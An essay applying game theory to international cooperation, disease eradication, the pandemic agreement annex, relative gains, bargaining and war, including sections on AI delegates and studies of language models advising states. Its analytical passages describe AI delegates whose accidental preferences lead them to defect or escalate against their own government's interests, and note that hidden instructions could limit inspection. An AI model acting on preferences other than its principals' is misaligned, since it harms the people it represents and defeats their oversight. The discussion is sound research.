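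Some of the difficulty is outside a forecaster's control. A good record on elections or wars would not show that an AI system can locate a tipping point that nobody has crossed. Hurlstone and colleagues also point out that the best way to reduce uncertainty about a threshold is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop. A precise forecast can also be discouraging. If the ten states learned that they needed 160 units, they would be right to give up on prevention and prepare for the damage.

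### Coordination and enforcement

Barrett concludes in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016) that states generally find it relatively easy to coordinate but struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements. If he is right, a treaty is more likely to succeed when its designers can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

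Barrett and Dannenberg give two examples. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the gases that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it. MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, set technical standards for oil tankers, and such standards become more worthwhile to adopt as more countries adopt them.

The ten-state example shows how trade restrictions could work. With the range from 70 to 130, complete safety costs each state 13. If nine states give 13 each and the tenth gives nothing, the tenth faces a 22 percent chance of catastrophe, or an average loss of 3.25, so free riding saves it 9.75. If each participating state also restricts trade with outsiders, as in a climate club, and this costs an outsider 1.1 per participant, then a state outside a club of nine loses 9.9. That is more than it saves by free riding, so it does better to join. If no state participates,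 there is no penalty and no reason to join. The game therefore has two equilibria again, and the states only need to coordinate on the better one.

### Diseases and the weakest link

Eradicating an infectious disease also involves a threshold, but every country has to cross it separately. If each infected person would infect R₀ others in a population without immunity, a country eliminates the disease by immunizing at least the fraction

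p\* = 1 − 1/R₀

of its people. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so p\* is about 83 percent. If p₁ to p_N are the fractions that N countries immunize, and R₀ is the same everywhere, eradication requires

min(p₁, …, p_N) ≥ p\*.

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, meaning that the result for everyone depends on the party that does the least. If nine countries immunize 90 percent of their people and a tenth country immunizes 60 percent, the disease survives and all ten have to keep vaccinating.

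Weakest-link problems often turn out to be coordination games, because each country has good reason to do its part once it expects the others to do theirs. In Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, however, the last country can be an exception. Suppose that eliminating the disease would cost this country a one-time sum E and then save it k every year on illness and vaccination. With an annual discount rate of r, that saving is worth k/r today, so the country eliminates the disease only if k/r ≥ E. Let K be the annual saving to the whole world. In this simplified form of Barrett's condition, eradication is a prisoner's dilemma when

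k/r < E < K/r.

For example, let E be $100 million and r be 3 percent, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.97. If the last country would save $2 million a year, elimination is worth $67 million to it, which is less than E, so it refuses. If the world would save $150 million a year, eradication is worth $5 billion, so the refusal is very wasteful. Success elsewhere makes the problem worse, because fewer infections arrive from abroad and the last country has less to gain from eliminating the disease.

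The other countries can pay the last country to take part. In this example, any sum above $33 million would persuade it, and the others would get the money back many times over. Barrett observes in *Eradication versus control* that such a return is unusual in global health. Rich countries that have eliminated measles gain little for themselves by financing partial control of it elsewhere, so such help amounts to aid, whereas financing eradication is an investment because it lets them stop vaccinating their own people.

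### Smallpox and the Cold War

Smallpox is the only human disease that states have eradicated, and the United States and the Soviet Union led the campaign together. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), rejected eradication in 1953. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a ten-year campaign and promised 25 million doses of vaccine, according to Jones & Bartlett Learning. The assembly agreed after what Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) describe as intense negotiations.

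For years the WHO budgeted only around $100,000 a year for smallpox eradication, and its member states approved an intensified campaign by only two votes, according to the history magazine Origins. By then President Lyndon Johnson had committed the United States to the campaign, partly because the war in Vietnam was damaging the country's reputation in poorer countries. The campaign's American director, D. A. Henderson, got on well with Dimitri Venediktov, by then the Soviet deputy health minister. The World Economic Forum's *At the height of the Cold War, the US and Soviet Union* (2016) says their rapport allowed the two sides to plan strategy and logistics together as well as donate vaccine. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977.

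Eradicating smallpox saved far more money than it cost. In *Eradication versus control*, Barrett estimates that about $100 million of international funding saved the world $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, those savings are worth $45 billion, or 450 times the funding. The exact ratio is debatable. Barrett's earlier figure was 90 to 1, and the Center for Global Development reports that countries where smallpox was endemic spent another $200 million. Counting all of that as extra spending would reduce the ratio to about 150 to 1.

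Eradicating smallpox saved the United States alone about $150 million a year, so it would have gained 50 times its outlay by paying the entire international bill. One great power therefore had enough reason to finance the campaign whatever the others did, which should have made eradication easy. But cash donations from all countries came to less than $200,000 a year for the first seven years, and Sweden and others had to fill gaps later. Barrett concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) that eradication "very nearly failed."

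One of Barrett's explanations is that the United States hoped others would pay and thought they should. If several rich states would each rather pay the whole bill than see the campaign fail, but would prefer that another state paid, they are playing chicken, and the campaign fails if they all hold out. His other explanation is that the savings were spread so thinly that no domestic group lobbied hard for them, which is another reason to doubt that a state acts on a single set of payoffs.

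Eliminating a disease takes ability as well as willingness. India had plenty to gain from eliminating smallpox and had tried to do so, but lacked the technical and managerial expertise. Polio is another example. In 2004 health officials expected to stop it by about 2005, and Barrett thought the incentives were good enough, but twenty years later wild polio was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

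A joint project of two Washington think tanks published CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* and treats the campaign as a precedent for cooperation between the United States and China. The campaign shows that bitter rivals can work together for more than a decade, but smallpox was an easy case in several respects. It had an effective vaccine and no animal hosts, and vaccinating villagers in a third country gave neither superpower a military advantage. Earlier attempts to eradicate malaria, yellow fever, yaws and hookworm had all failed.

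### Three games in a pandemic

States facing a new disease have to detect it, contain it and supply vaccines, and their incentives differ for each task.

Disease surveillance depends on countries reporting outbreaks that they might prefer to hide. Suppose an early report costs a country 10 in lost trade and travel, saves it 4 at home and saves other countries 30. Reporting leaves the country 6 worse off, so it stays quiet unless the others compensate it with more than that. Surveillance is also partly a weakest-link problem, since excellent laboratories in rich countries may not notice an outbreak that starts in a country that has none. AI systems that detect outbreaks from abroad could reduce the temptation to hide them, because a country gains very little from secrecy if foreigners will find out within days.

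Countries tend to do too little to contain disease, as they do to cut emissions, because when one country reduces infections, its neighbors import fewer cases and have less reason to control the disease themselves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies the theory of climate treaties to this problem. Barrett notes that a disease may be worth eradicating when it has just emerged, because fewer people need vaccinating, but not after it has become established. If states agree to act only after everyone is convinced of the danger, eradication may no longer be worthwhile.

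Vaccine supply is different because countries compete for the same doses. Countries with outbreaks hold samples and genetic data that manufacturers elsewhere need, so they could trade these for vaccines. Suppose that sharing a sample lowers the affected country's payoff by 5 and raises the payoff of a country with a vaccine industry by 20. In return, the producer promises doses that would raise the affected country's payoff by 12 and lower the producer's by 8. The affected country would gain 7 from the deal, and the producer would gain 12. But once the producer has the sample, it does better by 8 if it keeps the doses. The affected country can foresee this and may refuse to share. This is a commitment problem, in which a mutually beneficial deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it. A contract with a penalty above 8 would solve the problem, if someone could enforce it.

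### The Pandemic Agreement in December 2026

The World Health Assembly adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, according to the WHO. The United States had announced four months earlier that it would leave the organization. States cannot yet put the agreement into effect because it lacks an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which would set the terms for sharing samples and genetic data in return for vaccines, tests and treatments.

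States have been negotiating the annex since July 2025, and much of the dispute is about the commitment problem. At the opening of the September 2026 talks, almost every regional bloc that spoke emphasized contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts. African states have proposed going further and having countries or regions hold pathogen samples and data themselves. Manufacturers would get access only after accepting a data agreement and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

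This would achieve less if manufacturers can get the genetic sequences elsewhere, because a country that withholds its data would then have little to bargain with. Pakistan, speaking for its region at the November talks, replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return. Its argument is stronger on speed, which matters a great deal in an outbreak, than on how much leverage a country gains by withholding data.

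Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that negotiators at the September meeting were also still discussing more basic matters, including which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. The latest round ended on November 13 without a final text. According to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the negotiators now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly.

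A finished annex would still work only if countries complied with it. The WHO's constitution lets it adopt binding health regulations but, as Barrett points out, gives it no power to punish states that break them. Contracts with manufacturers could be easier to enforce, since companies answer to national courts. But a government that wants the doses at home could block their export, and the WHO could not overrule it.

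## What states and their AI systems are assumed to want

Governments sometimes turn down a deal that would benefit them because it would benefit a rival more. A government that does this cares about relative gains, meaning what its state gains compared with the rival, as well as absolute gains, meaning what its state gains itself. A government that blocks vaccine exports, by contrast, may simply want the doses for its own people. If the numbers in the three small games stand for material gains such as income or weapons, the calculations so far have assumed that only absolute gains matter.

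### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Suppose each state subtracts k times its rival's gain from its own. At k = 0 it cares only about absolute gains, and at k = 1 only about the difference between the two sides. The prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 − 3k, 3 − 3k | −5k, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, −5k | 1 − k, 1 − k |

In the repeated game, cooperation now requires

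δ ≥ (5 − (3 − 3k)) / (5 − (1 − k)) = (2 + 3k)/(4 + k).

The threshold is 0.5 at k = 0, about 0.78 at k = 0.5 and 1 at k = 1. Cooperation is impossible at k = 1 because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter defection.

The same subtraction changes the other two games:

| k | Prisoner's dilemma: discount factor needed | Stag hunt: confidence needed to cooperate | Chicken: value of backing down alone |
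|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 44% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 58% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 100% | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | Never cooperates | −1.5 |

Above k = 0.4, a stag hunt played once becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Chicken changes at a lower value, k = 0.2. If both states hold firm, each gets 0 whatever k is, but above 0.2 a state that backs down alone gets less than 0, so it would rather hold firm too. Two states with k = 0.3 would therefore both hold firm, and each would get its worst material outcome.

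### Grieco, Snidal and Powell

In the 1980s, scholars such as Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to argue that self-interested states can cooperate without a world government. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, accepted their premise that no authority stands above states but rejected their account of what states want. He belonged to the realist school, which holds that a state must worry about its partner's gains because nothing prevents today's partner from using them in a war tomorrow. He wrote a state's payoff as

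U = V − s(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's and s is its sensitivity to the gap. (Grieco's symbol for s is k.) Dividing by 1 + s gives the subtraction used above, with k = s/(1 + s), so s = 1 corresponds to k = 0.5.

Repeating the game does not answer this objection. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) notes that liberals cannot use a simple repeated prisoner's dilemma to dismiss realist claims about relative gains. The arithmetic supports this, since patience helps less as k rises.

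*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) finds that if states do seek relative gains, this impedes cooperation between two states, but matters much less if the underlying game isn't a prisoner's dilemma or if there are more than two competitors. For example, a stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the concern for relative gains is k = 0.5, but repetition can then sustain cooperation with a discount factor of only 0.2, compared with 0.78 in the original prisoner's dilemma.

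Suppose each of N states compares its own gain with the average gain of all the others, and states make deals in pairs. In a deal between A and B, A then gives B's gain a weight of only k/(N − 1). With k = 1, the required discount factor falls as the number of states grows, from 1 for two states to 0.78 for three, 0.65 for five and 0.56 for eleven.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it, and Snidal replied with a further proof that did not need the disputed assumptions. The vulnerable assumption in the example above is that Washington compares itself with the average of other states. If it compares itself only with Beijing, the 190 other states don't dilute its concern at all. Snidal conceded that relative gains may affect the pattern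 of cooperation when a few states dominate, as great powers do.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questioned a premise that the other two shared, that concern for relative gains belongs among a state's preferences. He traced this concern to the constraints that states face, especially whether war is a practical option. Suppose that A cares only about its own welfare, but each unit of B's lead adds 5 percentage points to the chance that B will seize something worth 20 to A. Each unit then lowers A's expected welfare by 1, so A behaves as Grieco's formula predicts with s = 1. If war would do B so much harm that it would never attack, A behaves as if s were 0.

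Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell's approach still seems the most useful of the three because it explains why k should differ between issues, as it presumably did for the Cold War superpowers, with a low k on smallpox and a high one on missiles. It also implies that a government should be careful about building a fixed k into an AI delegate. A value chosen for talks on advanced chips would be wrong for talks on vaccines. And if the delegate's payoffs already include the risk of war, subtracting the rival's gain would count that risk twice.

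### The nation and its government

A government's payoffs can also differ from its nation's. In the model of Harstad and Kessler, a party values each dollar of public money by an extra amount Δ while it holds office, because it can then spend the money on its own projects. It expects to hold office in any future period with probability p. The result is a present bias, the wish for later policy to be greener than today's, measured by

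β = 1 − (1 − p)Δ/b,

where b again measures how quickly further emission cuts become expensive. At β = 1 there is no bias. If the party has an even chance of holding office and Δ is 0.4 times b, β is 0.8.

A treaty that starts in the next period lets today's government bind tomorrow's. This gives it a reason to sign that has nothing to do with foreigners, and the limit on membership rises from three to

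m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/e²),

where e is the damage that a state's pollution does in each other country, as a fraction of the damage it does at home. With β = 0.8 and e = 0.1, as might be true of a mainly local habitat, eight states can join. Greenhouse gases do the same damage wherever they come from, so e = 1, and the limit stays at three however strong the bias is.

Harstad and Kessler are more hopeful about conventions, which demand the same effort from each member regardless of how many others join. No state signs one without present bias, but when β = 0.8, every state is willing to sign a convention that requires up to 50 percent more abatement than its governments would otherwise choose. This holds for climate too. They cite the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, which began with 23 countries and now has 172. For a global pollutant, however, a 50 percent increase is far below the best level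 for all states together, which with ten states would be 12.5 times what each would choose alone.

The argument depends on the treaty being the only way to bind later governments. Harstad and Kessler show that a government that can bind its successors domestically loses this reason to sign. An AI delegate that later governments could not alter would bind them in this way, so it could reduce participation in treaties even while keeping its own country's policy green. The delegate would also have to act on somebody's payoffs, and an instruction to serve the national interest doesn't specify whether those are the voters', the present government's or its successors'.

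### Delegates with different preferences

A state can benefit from being represented by someone who doesn't share its preferences. Thomas Schelling discussed this use of agents in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and John Vickers showed in 1985 that a firm's owners can earn more profit by hiring a manager who does not simply maximize profit.

Suppose government A, in a game of chicken, cares only about absolute gains but appoints a delegate with k = 0.3. The delegate holds firm whatever B does. If B can see this, B backs down and A gets 5. Without the delegate, A would average 5/3 in the equilibrium where both sides choose at random. But if both governments appoint such delegates, both delegates hold firm and both governments get 0, so the choice of delegate is itself a game of chicken.

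In 2005, Wolfgang Buchholz, Alexander Haupt and Wolfgang Peters found a similar temptation in environmental bargaining. In their model, voters elect politicians who care less about the environment than the voters do, because such politicians bargain harder with other countries.

A small version of the climate treaty model shows the cost. Suppose that two states bargain over emission cuts, with b = c = 1, and agree on the cuts that maximize the product of their negotiators' gains, which is John Nash's standard solution to a bargaining problem. Each government can send a faithful negotiator or a skeptic who counts climate damage at half its true value. The table gives the governments' true payoffs, with A's first:

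| | B sends a faithful negotiator | B sends a skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends a faithful negotiator** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.31, 0.60 |
| **A sends a skeptic** | 0.60, 0.31 | 0.38, 0.38 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both governments send skeptics, and each state cuts emissions by 0.5 instead of 1.

These advantages depend on the other side seeing the delegate. Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai studied this problem in *Unobserved Delegation* (1997). In the chicken example, if B can't see A's delegate, B has no reason to change its behavior and still backs down with probability 1/3. The delegate always holds firm, so government A gets an average of 5 × 1/3 = 5/3, the same as before. Telling B about the delegate wouldn't help, because a government without one could say the same thing.

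Delegates can also be more cooperative than their governments. In a stag hunt, a delegate that always cooperates gets its government 5 if the rival sees this and cooperates too, and both sides can safely appoint one. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side could appoint a delegate that loses 3 whenever it betrays a cooperator. Betraying a cooperator would then be worth 2 to the delegate, less than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But each government would gain by secretly replacing its delegate with a selfish one, which would get 5 and leave the other side with 0.

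### Deliberate and accidental preferences in AI delegates

Governments can choose an AI delegate's objective much more precisely than they can choose an ambassador's character. But they can also change that objective within minutes, so a rival that inspects a tough delegate can't be sure it will face the same one the next day. AI may therefore make strategic delegation easier to attempt but harder to benefit from, unless states find a way to make their commitment to an objective visible to rivals.

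A delegate may also have the wrong preferences by accident. Suppose a government with k = 0 and a discount factor of 0.7 is playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a rival that punishes defection forever. The government should cooperate, which is worth 3/0.3, or 10. But if its delegate has a k of 0.5, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.78, so the delegate defects. The government then gets 5 + 0.7/0.3, or about 7.3.

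The harm depends on the situation. In a repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9, the delegate would keep cooperating until k passed 0.76, so a moderate error would do no damage and might go unnoticed. In a single game of chicken, an error of just over 0.2 is enough to make the delegate always hold firm. A delegate could therefore serve well through years of trade talks and still be dangerous in its first crisis. The error can also benefit the government. If the rival sees that the delegate won't back down and gives way, the government has little incentive to fix it.

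If both sides use the same underlying model, each can learn something about the other's delegate by testing its own copy, although hidden instructions or further training would limit this. Both delegates would also share the model's errors. For example, a model with k = 0.3 would give both sides a delegate that holds firm in chicken, whereas two unrelated models might make different errors.

Some theorists argue that if two identical delegates facing identical situations must make the same choice, cooperation looks like the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, because each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The writer Douglas Hofstadter defended this reasoning in 1983 and called it superrationality. Most game theorists reject it because one delegate's choice doesn't cause the other's. In practice the situations would also differ, since one delegate would have instructions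 to serve the United States and the other to serve China. Researchers have begun to measure whether a language model gives the same advice to different countries.

### What language models advise states to do

The broadest test is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, divided equally among escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void and can either accept the old border or quickly move troops into the disputed area. The researchers swapped different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible answers, and put them to seven models from 2024.

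The models differed most on escalation, the only area where the differences were statistically significant. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended it less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was not to use it, but mostly switched to threats when the researchers offered that option. Much of a model's apparent aggression can therefore depend on the options offered. Every model recommended cooperation more than 75 percent of the time to each of the five great powers in the study.

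The advice also depended on which country received it. When the choice was between force and no force, Gemini, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. The results were mostly the same in the scenarios common to all five countries, so differences in the scenarios probably don't explain the gap.

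If Washington and Beijing both followed such a model in a game of chicken, the United States would tend to hold firm and China to back down. China's government would have good reason to reject that adviser, even if it had no complaint about the model's general level of aggression. (This is an inference, because the models answered isolated questions and did not play against each other.)

The study is limited because it asked questions only in English and tested models that are now far out of date. Most of the scenarios also have no correct answer, and the study has no human comparison, so the results can show that one model is more aggressive than another but not whether a model is too aggressive. A country facing an invasion, for example, may need advice that scores as escalatory.

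### The Greenland game

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) tried to infer players' payoffs from their choices. They simulated the dispute over US pressure to acquire Greenland, with language models playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose among eight actions, such as making an offer, applying economic pressure, appealing to an institution or conceding. They ran 3,604 games in total, with eight models.

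The wording of the scenario had a large effect on escalation. In the English games, players chose an escalatory action 10.7 percent of the time under a neutral description. The rate was 28.6 percent under a coercive description, which presented US acquisition as a real possibility, and 10.9 percent under one that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. All eight models escalated more under the coercive description, though the increase was very small for Claude Opus 4.7 and large for Kimi K2.6. Casting Russia as a spoiler reduced escalation from 22.2 to 16.1 percent, the opposite of what Adl and Williams had expected.

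They then looked for the payoff weights that would make each model's choices most likely, with every weight restricted to between −5 and 5:

| Model | Own gain | Reciprocity | Dislike of unequal gains | Respect for norms | Keeping commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.55 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 4.64 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.82 | 1.23 | 2.97 | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.19 | 0.19 | 5.00 | −1.17 | 0.30 |

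Kimi's estimated weights favored breaking norms, and it also escalated most in the English games, at 31.7 percent against 8.4 percent for Claude. But the sizes of the weights are unreliable. When Adl and Williams generated artificial choices from known weights and tried to recover those weights, the average error ranged from 56 to 106 percent of the weights' whole range, so they rely on the ranking of the models. Their theory also predicted that a model would cooperate if reciprocity and dislike of inequality outweighed its own gain by a certain formula. All eight models met that condition, Kimi by the widest margin.

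A more basic problem is that the archive mixes real model runs with output from a mock program that stood in for the models. Adl and Williams class none of the Danish or Chinese games as real, so they treat comparisons between languages as exploratory. But 49 of the 58 games in which the United States obtained concessions peacefully were in Danish or Chinese. There is therefore very little evidence for the finding that only three of the eight models could discover a peaceful route.

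Even the English sample contains flawed data. Its 77,137 decisions are the total from all 2,572 English games, minus 23 exclusions, and 317 of those games came from the mock program. The software also recorded a friendly offer whenever a call to a model failed, which happened in 9 to 14 percent of rounds, depending on the model. When Adl and Williams removed every game with such a failure, 5 of the 40 fitted weights changed sign.

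The effect of the coercive wording is probably real despite these problems. Mock games make up about 12 percent of the English sample, and if they are spread evenly across the descriptions, they could not alone explain a rise of 18 percentage points. The fitted weights are much less certain.

### Do the answers reveal preferences?

Economists infer preferences from choices, but this works only if the choices are consistent. Someone who picks a strike over sanctions, then sanctions over a strike when only the wording has changed, has not revealed a preference between them. One change of description nearly tripled escalation, which counts against the idea that a model has a fixed set of payoffs. This isn't conclusive, because the coercive description may also have changed what the models had reason to expect from the other players. People are sensitive to wording too, and neither study asked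 humans the same questions.

When asked what the United States should do, a model may also be giving the advice an expert would give, or predicting what the United States usually does, rather than choosing on its own behalf. Prediction would explain why models recommended force more readily to the United States and Britain, even if they had no preference about who should win. Adl and Williams partly accept this point, since they attribute their weights to a model under a particular role prompt and not to the model by itself.

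A rival facing an AI delegate needs to know what the delegate will do, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the delegate wants anything. But a prediction based on test answers is useful only if the delegate behaves the same way in real use, where the instructions will be different, the stakes higher and the exchange much longer than the test's five rounds.

Researchers could look for a stable k directly by asking a model to choose between a deal that gives its own state 3 and the rival 3, and one that gives its own state 2.5 and the rival 1. A model with k below 0.25 should take the first deal, and one with k above 0.25 the second. A series of such choices would narrow k down, and repeating them with different countries, languages and descriptions would show whether k holds steady. A k that varied with the rival could be sensible, for Powell's reasons. If k varied with the wording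 alone, no single table of payoffs would describe the model, and its own government could not tell which game the model was playing.

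## Private information and the risk of war

In a dispute that could end in war, a government that knows its own payoffs exactly may still have to guess its rival's, and a wrong guess can be disastrous. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of why. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should be a settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from finding it.

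Many older explanations of war don't explain why states fight instead of making a deal. If a state expects to gain more from a war than it will lose, that explains why it prefers war to doing nothing, but not to a deal on the terms that the war would probably produce. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that the view of war as a failure of bargaining has displaced the older approach in widely used textbooks.

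### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B are dividing a territory of size 1, and let x be A's share. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. The war causes losses of c_A to A and c_B to B, so the expected value of fighting is p − c_A for A and 1 − p − c_B for B.

A prefers peace if x is more than p − c_A. B receives 1 − x, so it prefers peace if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, which means that x is less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer peace when

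p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

The bargaining range is the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. Its width is c_A + c_B, the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so it exists whenever war is costly. In Fearon's illustration, two players are dividing $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

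In this model, a stronger state gets better terms but is no more likely to fight. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the range moves up by 0.3 and stays just as wide. Each side's costs are measured relative to its stakes, so c_A is small if A cares intensely about the territory, even if the war would be terrible.

The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that the states can divide whatever they are disputing. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and the states couldn't divide the throne between them. Fearon doubts that indivisibility often prevents agreement, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. The remaining obstacles are commitment problems, in which the states can't trust each other to keep a deal, and private information.

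### A demand that the rival might refuse

Suppose A would win a war with probability p = 0.5, and fighting would cost it c_A = 0.1. B is either resolute, with a cost of war of 0.05, or irresolute, with a cost of 0.35. B knows which it is, but A does not. A demands or seizes a share of the territory, and B must accept this or fight.

| A's demand | If B is resolute | If B is irresolute |
|---|---|---|
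| 0.55 | B accepts, A gets 0.55 | B accepts, A gets 0.55 |
| 0.85 | B fights, A gets 0.40 | B accepts, A gets 0.85 |

If A thinks that B is resolute with probability r, the larger demand is worth 0.85(1 − r) + 0.40r, or 0.85 − 0.45r. This is more than 0.55 if r is below two thirds. At r = 0.5, for example, A makes the larger demand, which is worth 0.625 on average, and accepts an even chance of war. A takes this risk even though both sides are rational and agree about who would win.

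Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, give the general condition for this kind of ultimatum. If B's cost is either c_L or c_H, with c_H the larger, A takes the risk when

r < (c_H − c_L) / (c_H + c_A).

Anything that reduces A's losses from war therefore makes A more willing to risk it. Suppose that r is 0.8, so A makes the safe demand. If A replaced its soldiers with drones and c_A fell from 0.1 to 0, the threshold would rise from 67 to 86 percent. A would then make the risky demand, and the chance of war would rise from 0 to 80 percent.

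### How better information can raise the risk

If A knew for certain which kind of rival it faced, it would demand 0.55 from a resolute B and 0.85 from an irresolute one, and there would be no war. But better intelligence that falls short of certainty does not always make war less likely.

Suppose again that A starts with a belief of 0.8, then acquires an intelligence system whose report lowers this belief to 0.5 one time in three and raises it to 0.95 otherwise. (The average is still 0.8, as it must be if A reasons correctly.) When its belief falls to 0.5, A makes the risky demand, which leads to war half the time, so the overall chance of war is 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six.

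| What A knows | Chance of war | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that r is 0.8 | 0% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| The imperfect report | 17% | 0.575 | 0.40 |
| B's type for certain | 0% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

A still wants the system, because it gains 0.025 on average. B loses 0.05, so the two states together are worse off.

If A instead starts with a belief of 0.5 and is already making the risky demand, a report that moves the belief to 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, reduces the probability of war from 50 to 10 percent. In this example, more information can increase the danger only if A is cautious to begin with.

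### Why states cannot simply tell the truth

Ignorance alone doesn't explain war, because A could ask B whether it would fight. But an irresolute B would lie, because it gets 0.45 if A believes it is resolute and only 0.15 if A knows the truth. Both types would therefore say they are resolute, and A would learn nothing.

Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." German leaders discounted the warnings because Russia would have had reason to give them even if it were bluffing. The German chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria to avoid looking like the aggressor. As a result, Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29, by which time backing down had become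 harder.

A message is more informative if sending it has drawbacks that would deter a bluffer. Fearon lists five common ways to send such a message: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing troops abroad, and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. But the most convincing signals often work by creating a real risk of war, which a resolute state fears less than an irresolute one does.

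Sometimes no negotiating procedure can avoid the risk of war. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which the winner of a war would take, and only B knows whether it is strong or weak. The two are equally likely. B would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and war costs A 0.1 and B 0.05. A strong B won't accept less than 0.65, so a procedure that always avoided war would have to give it at least that much. A weak B could get the same share by acting as if it were strong, which would leave A with at most 0.35. A can expect 0.40 from attacking, so it would rather fight.

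The chance of war here is at least 20 percent by Baliga and Sjöström's formula, even if the states can sign fully enforceable treaties. One arrangement that achieves this minimum gives B a share of 0.49 if it says it is weak. If B says it is strong, it faces a 40 percent chance of war and otherwise gets a share of 0.65. A strong B loses nothing by running this risk, because war is also worth 0.65 to it. A weak B has no reason to bluff, because its expected payoff would be 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.49, the same as if it said it was weak.

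War is much easier to avoid when only its costs are secret. In the earlier example, a mediator could propose an even split, which A and both types of B would prefer to war. The risk of war in that example came from A's ability to issue an ultimatum. Most of what states might hide about military AI concerns how well it would perform, so it probably belongs to the harder case.

### More accurate forecasts

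AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the platform Metaculus. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap could easily be due to chance, although four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against people with exceptional forecasting records, but its human predictions date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

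Such systems could reduce disagreements that arise simply because the problem is complicated. Two governments may study the same facts about weapons and tactics and reach different estimates of p, but their estimates should move closer together if both use equally good models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also note that advanced AI might be less subject to the emotions and cognitive limits that lead people to miscalculate. Better reasoning would not remove the danger in the examples above, because both states in them already reason perfectly.

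A rival's resolve is hard to forecast because the evidence is secret. Lake and Wan point out that if states can't see each other's private information, outside observers can't either, so war should be unpredictable. *War Is in the Error Term* compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. A government with good spies can forecast better than an outside observer, but public forecasting contests don't show how much AI would add to what the spies know.

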